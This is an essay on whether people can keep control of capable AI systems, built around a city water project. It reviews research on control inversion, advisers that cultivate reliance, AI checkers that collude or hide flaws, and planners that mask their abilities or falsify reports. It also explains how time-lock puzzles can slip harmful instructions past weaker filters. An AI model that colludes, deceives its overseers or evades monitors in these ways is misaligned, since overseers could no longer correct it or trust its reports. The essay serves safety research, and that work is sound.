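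Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans people can understand would shift the problem to what the system tells people. A system that aims to make their understanding as accurate as possible while reaching the stated goal could still cause harm by telling the truth. In a case a reader had suggested, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system truthfully tells him that he will soon die of it, he ends his life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the system instead aims at good results, whatever people believe, it may tell them something false that leads them to act well.

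Yudkowsky also wrote that anyone deciding to build such a system should understand exactly what is gained by requiring human approval of its plans, though he admitted that he had not got far in stating this precisely himself. The value of approval seems to vary a good deal. A councillor adds information when she rejects a plan to lay cable in a street she knows floods every spring, but not when she approves a pump specification because the summary calls it standard.

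### The slow chief executive

While the difficulties so far concern the planner, the executor's influence has more to do with speed. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, imagines a human CEO who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her fast-growing company. Her staff do ten weeks of work during her eight-hour day, and more than a week of work in the hour she spends thinking about a proposal.

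In *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic retells the story and explains what would follow. The employees mean well, but they can't wait weeks for each decision, so they find procedures that don't need her. Authority gradually moves to the people who are there to use it. Clark finds this persuasive. The same would probably happen in the city. Crews stand idle while a design change waits for the monthly meeting, so the water department asks for standing approval of changes below a certain cost. This saves money, and the next year the department asks for a higher limit. Each request is reasonable, but after a few years the council votes on almost nothing that affects where the water goes.

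Aguirre holds that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can comprehend it, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The council can write everything on this list except comprehension into a contract, and without comprehension it may not dare to shut down a system that keeps the water flowing.

He gives three reasons for thinking that people could not meet these requirements with a *superintelligent* system, one far beyond human ability. First, control would set people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Second, companies and states in a race have reasons to delegate more and more, and to neglect safeguards. The third reason bears most directly on the city. Even if such a system were perfectly aligned, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible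 or meaningless. Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it increasingly absorbs power rather than granting it to its user as a tool would. He allows that controlled superintelligence may be possible in theory, through formally verified systems that developers extend slowly and with extreme care.

The analogy with a chief executive supports a weaker claim than that. Shareholders act more slowly than the companies they own, and many meet only once a year, but they often get what they want by deciding few things, setting limits in advance, and relying on auditors and courts that work at the company's speed. Similarly, a council could forbid any reduction in chlorine without its consent and leave the scheduling alone. The analogy is strongest where nobody can predict which small decisions will matter and nobody else is fast enough to monitor them.

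### Whether people can simply ignore the advice

If the council let AI advise and left the digging to human contractors, it could turn down any piece of advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that a user who is free to reject each piece of advice may still stop doing so over a long relationship with an adviser. His example is a person who starts asking an AI for driving directions. They are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she could not work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the AI.

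Oberman represents this with a quantity ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next by the rule

ε(next) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.15 and δ is 0.05 at every council meeting. A council that starts with no reliance follows the advice on 15 percent of decisions after one meeting and on half after five, and levels off at three-quarters.

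Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round will try to build reliance once it gives enough weight to later rounds. In his worked example, the adviser does best by answering straightforwardly in sessions of fifteen rounds and by cultivating reliance in sessions of sixteen. A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so checking how much each message changes what the person does would not detect it.

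In the model, a test that finds the adviser's influence to be small on the day of deployment guarantees almost nothing about later years. A cap imposed from outside, such as having the council's engineers settle a fixed share of designs without AI, limits how much people lose of what they could still secure for themselves. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither measure recovers what people have already lost by following bad advice. Oberman describes his rule for reliance as a caricature, and in his model people either obey or carry on as before. Real people also use advice to make their own plans, as when a driver infers from an odd detour that there is traffic ahead. The results are worst cases for an adviser with the wrong incentives, but they count against the belief that an adviser is safe merely because it can't act.

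### Software and experts

Many people will find this argument exaggerated. The main counterargument, according to AI Impacts, is that owning superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Yudkowsky himself observed that most software never asks permission. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mixture without consulting anyone, and people don't mind because they have no goals at that level. People also depend on human experts, as patients do on a surgeon and the council always has on its engineers.

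The objection shows that people can depend on a more capable party and still keep control, so the four premises can't establish their conclusion from a gap in ability alone. The familiar cases suggest that the premises must also show that the weaker party can't readily judge the result. A driver using a map program chose the destination and knows whether she has reached it. A bad route delays her by ten minutes, and she finds out the same day. In the water project, a laboratory can cheaply measure lead at the tap, so on that goal the council is nearly in the driver's position. The council is much less able to judge a reservoir site, whose faults may take twenty years to appear, or a claim about what would have happened under a plan it never saw.

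The range of tasks the software can do matters too. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AI systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. He argues that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence makes people so effective, and would allow machines to replace them altogether. A map program has only one of the three. Agents that finish a day's software work on their own have come closer to combining them, so the long, reassuring record of narrow software is a weaker guide to a system that both plans and runs a city's water supply.

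Human experts do combine all three, but the council can ask a second engineer, with a separate career and reputation to protect, to check the first one's work. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, illustrates the lack of such help with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to appoint an adult to run it until he grows up. He has no adult allies, and interviews, trial periods and references can't show him which of the many candidates care about his interests and which are only good at seeming to. Everyone able to judge the candidates is also a candidate. If he had an honest lawyer, he could cope with a manager far cleverer than himself.

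There is little direct evidence on how far delegation to AI has this effect. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, that might let an AI system escape control. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. More importantly for the city, the review covers only AI that actively works against its overseers. It leaves out what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition or trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. The four premises describe passive loss of control, so the review neither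 supports nor undermines them.

### Letting a well-aligned system decide

Some people accept the argument and are not worried by it. If the planner and executor want what the residents want, the residents will get good water, and it hardly matters who decided where the pipes went. The computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), similarly argue that greater intelligence in an AI is no threat as long as the AI strives only to help people achieve their own goals. This view looks strongest where people decide badly. *Who is controlling whom* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) considers armed conflict, policing and disaster relief, where people act on little information and under stress, and discusses the idea of having AI control the humans. A water main that bursts at three in the morning might be a civilian example.

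Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control it waits for no command and takes the passenger to the gym, because it believes that exercise would do him good.

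Further down the list, a foolish order does less damage, but people have less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or let a protective AI control them, but that neither option gives them both control and safety. He is writing about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he is asking for perfect control and perfect safety. A city already lives with partial control and partial safety. It might want its system to interpret "stop digging" sensibly, by closing the open trenches first, but not to reschedule the whole project to protect residents' health.

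Uuk and colleagues say that an AI system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable. Aguirre says that control over a superintelligence would be impossible or meaningless even if it were perfectly aligned. They disagree partly because they use alignment to mean different things. The researcher G Gordon Worley III, whose definition Yampolskiy reproduces, calls an AI *A* aligned with a person *H* over a set of choices if, whenever *H* values *y* at least as highly as *x*, *A* does too. In symbols, *U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*). This definition compares how the person and the AI rank outcomes, but doesn't specify who chooses between them. A planner could satisfy it without ever consulting the council. If the council valued its right to change course, and the ranking covered that right too, an aligned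 planner would protect it. But the planner would still decide how much that right was worth compared with cleaner water.

In *A new control problem*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) separates several dimensions of control: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, whether the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and how often they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. A well-aligned planner fully meets the first but may do badly on all the others. On this account, alignment can't replace the other parts of control.

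Nyholm doubts, though, that more control is always better. Controlling another person is wrong in itself, and some philosophers think that AI systems could become persons. He is sceptical about that, but argues that complete control over a robot made to resemble a human being would still represent something wrong. Such robots create a dilemma, since it may be unsafe to lose control of them and objectionable to have it. He would avoid building them without a very strong reason. A water planner with no face or personality hardly raises this problem, and his argument favours control over systems of that sort. When an organisation pursues its goals through AI, he suggests, the AI may count as an extension of the organisation's own agency. Controlling it is then a form of self-control, which many philosophers value for its own sake. He also cites Martha Nussbaum, who includes control over one's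 environment, with the right to take part in politics, among the capabilities that make up a dignified life. On this view, residents who received excellent water from a system they could not influence would have lost something, though they might think it a fair exchange.

Even people who would accept that downside must first find out whether the system is aligned. In Worley's final statement of the problem, the AI must learn a person's values, and the person must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. Good behaviour during a trial period is weak evidence, for the same reason as in Cotra's example of the eight-year-old. Checking whether the AI is honest might not settle the question either. Yampolskiy quotes a comment that if a friendly AI would sometimes deceive people for their own benefit, catching an AI in a deception does not show that it is unfriendly.

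People who would trust an aligned system to decide still have a reason to keep control until somebody has verified that the system is aligned. If the council gives up the power to replace the planner and the planner turns out to be misaligned, the council may be unable to reverse that decision, whereas keeping the power over an aligned planner means some delay and some duplicated staff. The verifier has to judge a system that knows more about the water supply, and perhaps about its judges, than the council does.

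## The view that a second, equally capable AI can keep the first in check

A second AI system could know as much about the water supply as the planner does. The council could have it look for faults in the planner's work, much as it might pay another engineering firm to review the first firm's drawings. The second system could follow the hydraulic model even though the councillors still couldn't. If a plan had to pass that review to be chosen, the planner would have less to gain from slanting it.

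In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems because institutions already control other institutions. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, quotes him on this. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish a fuller version of the idea.

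The standard objection is *collusion*, meaning cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people who set them to check one another. If the planner and the checker both had a goal the council didn't share, the checker could choose not to report problems with the plan. Drexler accounts for this by treating every part of the arrangement as a possible colluder and asking what would make collusion a losing strategy, even for a purely self-interested superintelligent system.

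### Drexler's conditions

Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it. The last column applies them to the city.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | In the water project |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several planners and a dozen checkers |
| A partial plot is enough | One defector spoils the plot | Any single checker can send a plan back to the council |
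| Similar systems with shared histories and aims | Diverse systems, some with opposed aims | Checkers come from different developers and earn rewards for faults that planners try to avoid |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Checkers read the plan and its data but can't message the planner |
| Repeated dealings in which each system sees what the others do | Single decisions, mostly out of one another's sight | A checker reviews one plan and keeps no memory of it |
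| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | A checker doesn't learn who wrote the plan or who else is reviewing it |

The effect of adding more AI systems depends mainly on whether any one of them can stop a bad plan or a few of them can carry one out. Suppose a plan contains a fault that any honest checker would report, and each checker independently has a 90 percent chance of joining a cover-up. If one report is enough to expose the fault, the cover-up succeeds 90 percent of the time with one checker, 35 percent with ten and 12 percent with twenty. But suppose three agents can commit a fraud together by ordering, inspecting and paying for pipe that nobody laid. If each agent independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing, the chance that at least three are willing rises from 7 percent among ten agents to 32 percent among twenty.

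These figures assume that each system decides independently. Ten copies of one model would probably all join the cover-up or all refuse, so the cover-up's chance of success would stay near 90 percent however many copies the city ran. Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, people must count several copies as a single source of information.

Repeated dealings help collusion for the same reason they help price-fixing. Two contractors who bid against each other every month can keep prices high because each can punish the other next month for undercutting. Contractors who meet only once cannot punish each other this way. Similarly, a checker that overlooks a fault can expect a favour in return only if it will deal with the planner again and one of them has a record of what happened.

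*Common knowledge* means that every system knows the circumstances, knows that the others know them, and so on. Without it, a checker that stays silent can't tell whether another checker is about to report the same fault.

### Why this might also be the practical way to build

Safety measures usually have drawbacks, and people under pressure drop them. Drexler argues that builders have ordinary reasons to adopt these. A city would want several competing proposals because competition improves them, and varied critics because each catches errors that the others miss. Critics whose job is to find faults will already have aims opposed to the planners'. Engineers already limit the connections between the parts of a large system to avoid unwanted dependencies. They also like to use a fixed model for a series of jobs because its results are stable, and such a model makes each decision without reference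 to the previous one. Training for a particular task tends to supply the information that task needs and leave out much of the wider situation.

This is convincing for the competing proposals and the varied critics, but less so for the rest. Developers train the most capable general models on a large share of everything people have written, including essays about AI systems that check one another. The city could hide from a checker which system wrote the plan, but not the fact that such arrangements exist. Memory is also hard to remove, because although a checker can read a finished plan and forget it, an executor that digs up streets for ten years has to remember what lies under them. A dozen checkers from different developers would also cost more than one good product, and a water department short of money might well cut the ones that found nothing last year.

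Drexler argues against the claim that highly capable systems will inevitably collude. To refute it, he only has to show that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of two systems that did collude wouldn't prove him wrong. But this also means his argument gives little reassurance to a city whose arrangement meets few of his conditions. A council that buys one planner and one checker has the smallest possible number of actors, and the two will deal with each other for years. If both come from the same developer, they are probably similar too. Drexler's argument supports using a large and varied set of reviewers much more strongly than it supports using a second system to watch the first.

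### Competition for people's favour

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, defended checks between AI systems by looking at how people deal with stronger parties. He was answering John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who had compared such schemes to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla.

Shulman replied that weaker and less informed parties routinely do better when several stronger ones compete for their approval than when they face a monopoly. Customers do better when companies compete, partly because companies work hard to prove that their products are better than their rivals'. Even ruthless politicians treat people better when they could lose an election, and Shulman gives the absence of famines as an example. Small states get better terms when more than one great power wants them as an ally. People who rely on science get more truth from rival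 researchers who sometimes refute one another than from an intellectual monopoly.

He also thought the comparison with monsters was wrong to treat a checker as a second monster added to the first. The city has a given amount of computing power, which it can use to run two copies of system A, one A of twice the size, or an A alongside a B. The total capability is about the same in each case. But with A and B, the council has something of value that it can give to either, so it can favour the more helpful one and then do the same with their successors.

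In the city, the reward might be the contract for the next district. During training, the reward is more direct, because developers compare a model's responses and reinforce the ones that people rate more highly. This works whether or not the AI system wants money.

The examples vary in how much the weaker party can see. Voters notice a famine, and a customer soon finds out whether a washing machine works. The council can judge lead in tap water about as easily, but a reservoir site is harder to judge. Science may be the best comparison here, because most people can't repeat an experiment and still benefit from a contest among those who can. But they benefit because scientists can build a reputation by exposing a rival's mistake, and other scientists can confirm the mistake.

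Another participant in the discussion objected that competition between the powerful can also lead them to exploit the weak more ruthlessly, depending on whether the weak can choose between them. The city has that choice only if it can actually switch systems. If only the planner can manage the network it designed, the council can't give the checker the job, even if it prefers the checker.

### The child who lets the candidates judge one another

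In Cotra's example of the eight-year-old who inherits a company, every adult able to judge the candidates is also a candidate. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggests that the child might use this to his advantage by getting the candidates to assess and criticise one another, so that he only has to verify basic factual claims. Suppose one candidate says that a clause in a rival's proposed contract would let the rival sell the company on her first day. The child can read the clause without understanding corporate law.

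Karnofsky proposes that AI systems criticise one another's plans, randomly audit one another's behaviour and examine one another's internal workings for signs of dangerous aims. The auditors would be rewarded differently from the systems they audit. For example, a planner might be rewarded for producing plans the council rates highly, and a checker for finding convincing evidence that a highly rated plan is misleading.

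A misaligned checker might still prefer to hide what it finds. Karnofsky's example is flaws in computer security. A single flaw is often of little use until combined with others, so a system with hidden aims might save it for later. But if developers train a system only to find and fix flaws, revealing one is rewarded more than almost anything else it can do. Karnofsky then imagines several such systems, each of which has to find flaws that the others missed to score even moderately well. If they are different enough, none can predict what the rest will report, so saving a flaw is unlikely to be worthwhile. If four rivals each had an independent 50% chance of reporting the flaw, it would stay secret one time in sixteen.

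Audits by people can train a system to deceive people. Karnofsky suggests that deceiving AI auditors might be harder to learn, because the system would have to fool something like copies of itself. This is in tension with Drexler's advice, since a checker that closely resembles the planner may be hard to fool but easy to collude with. Karnofsky proposes a mix of checkers, some of which could be less capable but safer because of how they are limited. A powerful system would then have to deceive a range of checkers with different strengths.

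Karnofsky thinks the scheme could fail if the systems coordinated against people, or if their disputes became too hard for people to judge. He compares people to a child and the AI systems to adults. If one adult says that another is deceiving the child and the other denies it, he thinks it is "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could find out the truth.

### The constitutional comparison

A Foresight Institute chapter models its approach on the United States Constitution, which gave each official only the power needed for the job and deliberately set institutions against one another. This slowed government down, which the chapter considers an advantage because the friction reduces more serious risks. James Madison's problem was how to make a government run by people strong enough to control the governed while also making it control itself. The chapter treats this as an early version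 of the alignment problem. The founders couldn't count on rulers who wanted the right things, so they designed a structure mainly to avoid tyranny.

This lowers the standard a checker has to meet. It has to stop the plans that would poison people or bankrupt the city, but it doesn't have to find the best water plan or even recognise it. Delay is also acceptable for some decisions. Waiting a month while checkers read the reservoir plan does little harm compared with building the reservoir in the wrong place, though nobody would accept such a delay in repairing a burst main.

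The same chapter recommends combining several ways to control an agent: choosing it carefully, inspecting its internals, restricting what it may do, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, the city might let its purchasing agent buy pipe only from approved suppliers. The agent could still buy the worst pipe they sell if it gained by doing so, and someone would have to look at its incentives as well as its permissions to see that risk.

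The comparison is limited because judges, legislators and presidents have roughly the same abilities as the citizens they govern, and find it hard to conspire in secret or trust one another's promises. The chapter itself warns that AI systems might become better than people at making binding commitments to one another.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

If a checker does report a fault, people still have to be able to tell whether the report is right. In the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Shulman's hopes for AI help with alignment depended on alignment being a problem that enough human researchers could have solved alone. Shulman said no, because people can confirm far more than they can do themselves.

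To test a new water main for leaks, for example, a crew fills it with water, closes both ends, raises the pressure above its normal level and watches a gauge for a few hours. Any councillor could see from a falling needle that the main leaks, even though few of them could lay one. They wouldn't have to trust the contractor either, as long as somebody else supplied the gauge.

A fault in a design that exists only on a computer can be much harder to find than to confirm. Suppose the planner says that the hospital will keep its water even if any five of the network's 200 valves jam shut. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five valves, so at one simulation per second the city's engineers would need 80 years to try them all. A capable checker might find a bad combination by understanding how the network behaves. Once the checker names the five valves, the engineers can confirm the fault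 with one simulation, or a crew can close those valves one night and measure the pressure at the hospital.

If the planner's claim is true, the planner could instead supply a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A short program can check each step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. They would still have to check that the proof describes the real network, including any pipes missing from the map.

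A checker's warning is often easier to verify than its report that it found nothing wrong. A warning can point to one combination of valves, whereas a clean report covers all 2.5 billion combinations and could come from an honest, lazy or colluding checker. The city could test the checker by planting known faults in some plans and counting how many it reports, although a colluding checker might recognise the planted ones.

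The gap between the checker's ability and that of the council and its engineers, written earlier as *b* − *h*, therefore depends on what people have to do. It may be very wide for finding the five valves and close to zero for confirming that they matter. It stays wide when a warning comes with nothing people can test. If the checker says that the reservoir will silt up in thirty years, or that residents would have been happier with a plan nobody drafted, the council has to weigh one argument against another. *Debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, is meant to make such arguments easier to judge.

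### What the case assumes

The two systems have to differ enough that one can catch faults the other misses. Coming from separate companies doesn't guarantee this, because two developers may use similar data and training methods. Their systems could then miss the same fault without colluding.

People also have to be able to reward the more honest system enough that it gains more by reporting a fault than by keeping quiet. Suppose a checker gains *r* when people confirm its warning, people confirm a true warning with probability *v*, and the checker would gain *s* by keeping quiet. It does better by reporting only if *v* × *r* is greater than *s*. If *r* is 10 and *s* is 4, people have to confirm more than 40 percent of true warnings. A bigger reward can partly make up for people's poor judgment, but it also increases the incentive to invent faults. If people accepted false warnings as often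 as true ones, they would reward the more alarming system, whether or not it was honest.

Finally, people need verdicts they can use. Shulman told 80,000 Hours in another interview that even if AI systems can give excellent and honest advice, society may need to do a lot of work to be able to trust, verify and test it. He added that this ability has to grow faster than AI disinformation and manipulation. In the city, the work might include funding a laboratory that neither developer controls, keeping engineers who can run a simulation without either AI's help, and recording which of the checker's warnings turned out to be right.

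## The argument that a second AI leaves the question of control open

Suppose the checker reports that the river plan will leave the city short of water in dry years, and the planner answers that the checker has misread the flow records. The council now has two expert opinions, but it still can't interpret the flow records itself. Sceptics hold that any checker would leave people in this position. If the planner's ability is *a* and the checker's is *b*, their argument must cover three cases: the checker is less able than the planner (*b* < *a*), equally able (*b* = *a*) or more able (*b* > *a*).

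### A weaker, an equal or a stronger checker

The planner can outwit a weaker checker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this for a filter that screens requests to a powerful language model and runs much faster than the model. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't tell the request from an innocent one because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. A dishonest supplier might use this method to get an order for substandard pipe past a weaker checker. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they point out that real attacks on computer systems have often started as contrived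 examples.

A weaker checker may also misjudge how able the planner is. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes a judge by the cases it can tell apart. If a planner can tell apart every case its judge can, and knows how the judge perceives them, it can answer as though it noticed no more than the judge does. The judge's tests can therefore show that the planner has an ability, but can't show that it lacks one unless the planner cooperates. Researchers have proposed giving weaker overseers more computing power or having capable systems debate in front of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, warns that they might not work on superhuman systems.

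A checker as able as the planner may catch the planner's tricks, but the council has no more reason to trust the checker than it has to trust the planner. Ball and colleagues make the same point about filters, arguing that one as powerful as the model it screens would itself need aligning. If the council could establish that the checker was trustworthy, it could use the same method on the planner or give the checker the planner's job.

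If the checker is more able than the planner, it is the system people most need to check. They could add a third system to check it and a fourth to check the third, but the last one would always be unchecked. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee that the checker finds the fault. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter does more computing than the model. The proof applies where the harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself.

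In all three cases, someone on the council has to decide whom to believe, and the gap between the planner and the people, *a* − *h*, is as wide as before.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. A supervisor simple enough to avoid this limit can inspect only part of what a general AI system does, and the system could misbehave in the rest. One that could represent all of the system's behaviour would itself be a general system, so the theorem would apply to it. He then imagines a tower of such supervisors, all able to rewrite themselves, and proves that no finite tower gives an unconditional guarantee about the system at the bottom,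 because nothing certifies the supervisor at the top.

The theorem has limited importance for a city because it only rules out a single method that works on every system and guarantees its behaviour through all later changes. It doesn't stop engineers from checking one particular system, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can sometimes verify a fixed system at one moment. The council could forbid changes to the planner between reviews. It could also settle for less than an unconditional guarantee, as it does when it buys a pump or hires an engineer.

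### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

In 2022, John Wentworth made the comparison with Godzilla that Carl Shulman replied to. Wentworth borrowed it from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who was mocking the idea of using software to correct the errors of faulty hardware. Wentworth applied it to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a partly trusted AI helps build its successor.

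He called these plans *brittle*, because one unforeseen problem ruins them. People turn to AI for help with problems they can't notice themselves, so they won't notice if that help fails. The city council wants a checker because nobody on its staff can follow the hydraulic model. If the checker overlooks an error in the model, nobody else is likely to find it before the pipes are laid.

Wentworth worried that lists of known failures give false comfort, since people may think a plan will work once someone has dealt with everything on the list. He argued that a mayor of Tokyo should refuse to set one monster on another even if he can't find a flaw in his experts' scheme. One reader objected that this argument would count against any solution, just as someone could tell any aircraft designer that the plane might still crash. The objection is a fair reply to the appeal to intuition, but it doesn't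 answer the point about recovery, because aircraft designers have learned from crashes that everyone could see.

Several readers pointed out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers use error-correcting codes, which store extra information to detect and repair wrong bits. The simplest code keeps three copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy is wrong one time in 1,000, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

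Wentworth replied that these codes rest on a very well understood theory of information, which Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming founded. He would be much more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if alignment had anything similar, such as a method that provably detected two errors and corrected one. Another reader pointed out that ordinary reliability engineering assumes faults occur at random and mostly independently, whereas a misaligned planner might choose the faults that its checker tends to miss. The three-in-a-million calculation would then be invalid.

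Another defence of extra checkers is that each one must lower the chance that all of them fail together, unless they fail in exactly the same cases. Wentworth answered that this is true only if the new safeguard can't cause failures of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet scheme effectively, describes one way a safeguard could cause failures. If AI systems help to write the monitors, tests and logs that later oversee AI, a misaligned system can attack that oversight.

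One reader suggested that people start with an ordinary policeman, whom they understand, instead of a monster. They would have him help create a slightly more capable policeman who still does what the first one wants. They would repeat this until they had a very powerful police force, or until the latest policeman warned that he didn't know how to avoid making the next one a Godzilla. Wentworth pictured a hundred creatures, ranging smoothly from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to restrain the next while the mayor gives orders to the policeman. He thought the extra levels only made failure more certain. If each link in a chain of a hundred held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 37 percent of the time. The reader answered that people could build many interlinked chains, so that the failure of one link wouldn't matter. Wentworth's picture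 also omits the best part of the proposal, that people can stop extending the chain when a policeman warns them about the next step.

Wentworth thought such a plan would get its robustness from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI systems. With excellent interpretability tools, in his view, using one AI to watch another might well work, but so might the same plan without the second AI, which adds complexity and might do net harm. This is a good reason to fund work on understanding the planner, but a weaker one for doing without a checker, because people may need AI help to examine a system as large as the planner, as in Karnofsky's proposal that AI systems audit one another's internal workings.

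### A city governed by children

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the same kind of plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, which helps the children, and the children can reward anyone who informs on a plot from a chest of treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on the site, they make the same prediction about a city whose laws require people to obey mice.

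This directly challenges Shulman's case for competition, because the council can reward an honest checker only while it controls the city's money. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI systems powerful enough to take the reward. If the planner can't take it, their story gives little reason to expect competition to fail.

They also argue that the stakes would be unusual if people used misaligned AI systems to work out how to align a superintelligence. Success would end those systems' chances of getting what they want, so, unlike in a water project, their reason to cooperate against people would be strongest just as the work neared completion.

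Their two questions about the monitors apply to systems of any strength. The first is whether the monitors would be clever enough to understand every trick, yet simple enough that nobody had to worry about being betrayed by them. The second is what people would do after the monitors caught an AI cheating. If the checker proves that the planner falsified pressure readings, the council can dismiss the planner, but it will then need another one, perhaps from developers who don't know why the first one cheated. Retraining the planner might make it honest, or only better at hiding what it does.

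### Abilities that don't fit on one scale

The three cases cover every possibility only if a single number can rank the planner and the checker. Mahran's account of judging shows why one number often can't. Suppose the water plan has four versions, which combine adequate or too-low pressure with water that is either safe or acidic enough to dissolve lead from old pipes. A checker that sees only pressure sorts them into two pairs, and one that sees only acidity sorts them into two different pairs. Each misses a difference the other catches, so neither is sharper, but together they can tell all four plans apart.

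Mahran proves that adding a monitor helps a group distinguish more cases only if the new monitor can tell apart two cases that the existing group together could not. A third checker that also has data only on pressure adds nothing, even if it is fast and cheap to run. A checker that is worse than the planner at almost everything can still be useful if it has data on acidity.

He proves a similar result about sources of information. Suppose the planner can falsify its own progress reports but can't alter the pressure gauges or the laboratory results. If the council compares all three sources, the planner can hide only what both the gauges and the laboratory miss. For example, if it reported an open main as closed, a gauge that registers the flow would reveal the false report. The weaker party needs access to something the planner doesn't control, and a gauge may be better for this purpose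 than a cleverer checker.

A single scale is a better approximation for systems that learned from much the same material and have similar strengths. If both were trained on manuals that barely cover old lead pipes, they may both miss the acidity. A single scale also fits questions that require someone to weigh everything together, such as whether the river plan is better for the city overall than repairing leaks first. Several specialists can each confirm their own part of the answer even if none of them can confirm the whole.

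### Whether checking is as hard as doing

A weaker checker is bound to fail only if checking a plan takes about as much ability as making it, which isn't true of choosing pipe sizes for a water network. *Optimal Design of Water Distribution Networks by Discrete State Transition Algorithm* (2013) uses a standard program, called a hydraulic solver, to calculate the flows and pressures in a given network. Choosing the best combination of the pipe sizes that manufacturers sell is a separate problem and is *NP-hard*, which means no known method always finds the best answer without the work growing explosively as the network grows. *An enhanced simulation-based iterated local search metaheuristic* (2020) traces the proof to a 1984 paper. With 100 pipes and ten possible sizes for each, there are 10<sup>100</sup> combinations. A checker that could never have found the planner's design could still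 run the solver once, see whether every tap gets enough pressure, and add up the cost, though confirming that no cheaper design exists would be much harder.

This can also end the regress of checkers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calls the short program that checks a formal proof a "trust anchor". More complicated checkers can extend it but must keep returning to it. People can read such a program themselves, so they don't need another AI to vouch for it.

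But before anyone can run the solver or check a proof, somebody has to write down what the plan must achieve. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that verification takes little effort only once this specification exists, and that any weakness in it carries over into every later verdict. If the city's requirements cover household taps but omit fire hydrants, even a perfect checker will approve a network that can't supply enough water to fight a fire.

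Researchers disagree about how common the easy cases are. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wentworth takes nearly the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks most things in his house have avoidable flaws that he would have paid to fix had he known about them, because companies have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. He says he couldn't verify that a refrigerator is the best one for him even with a mathematical proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to judge the proof's assumptions.

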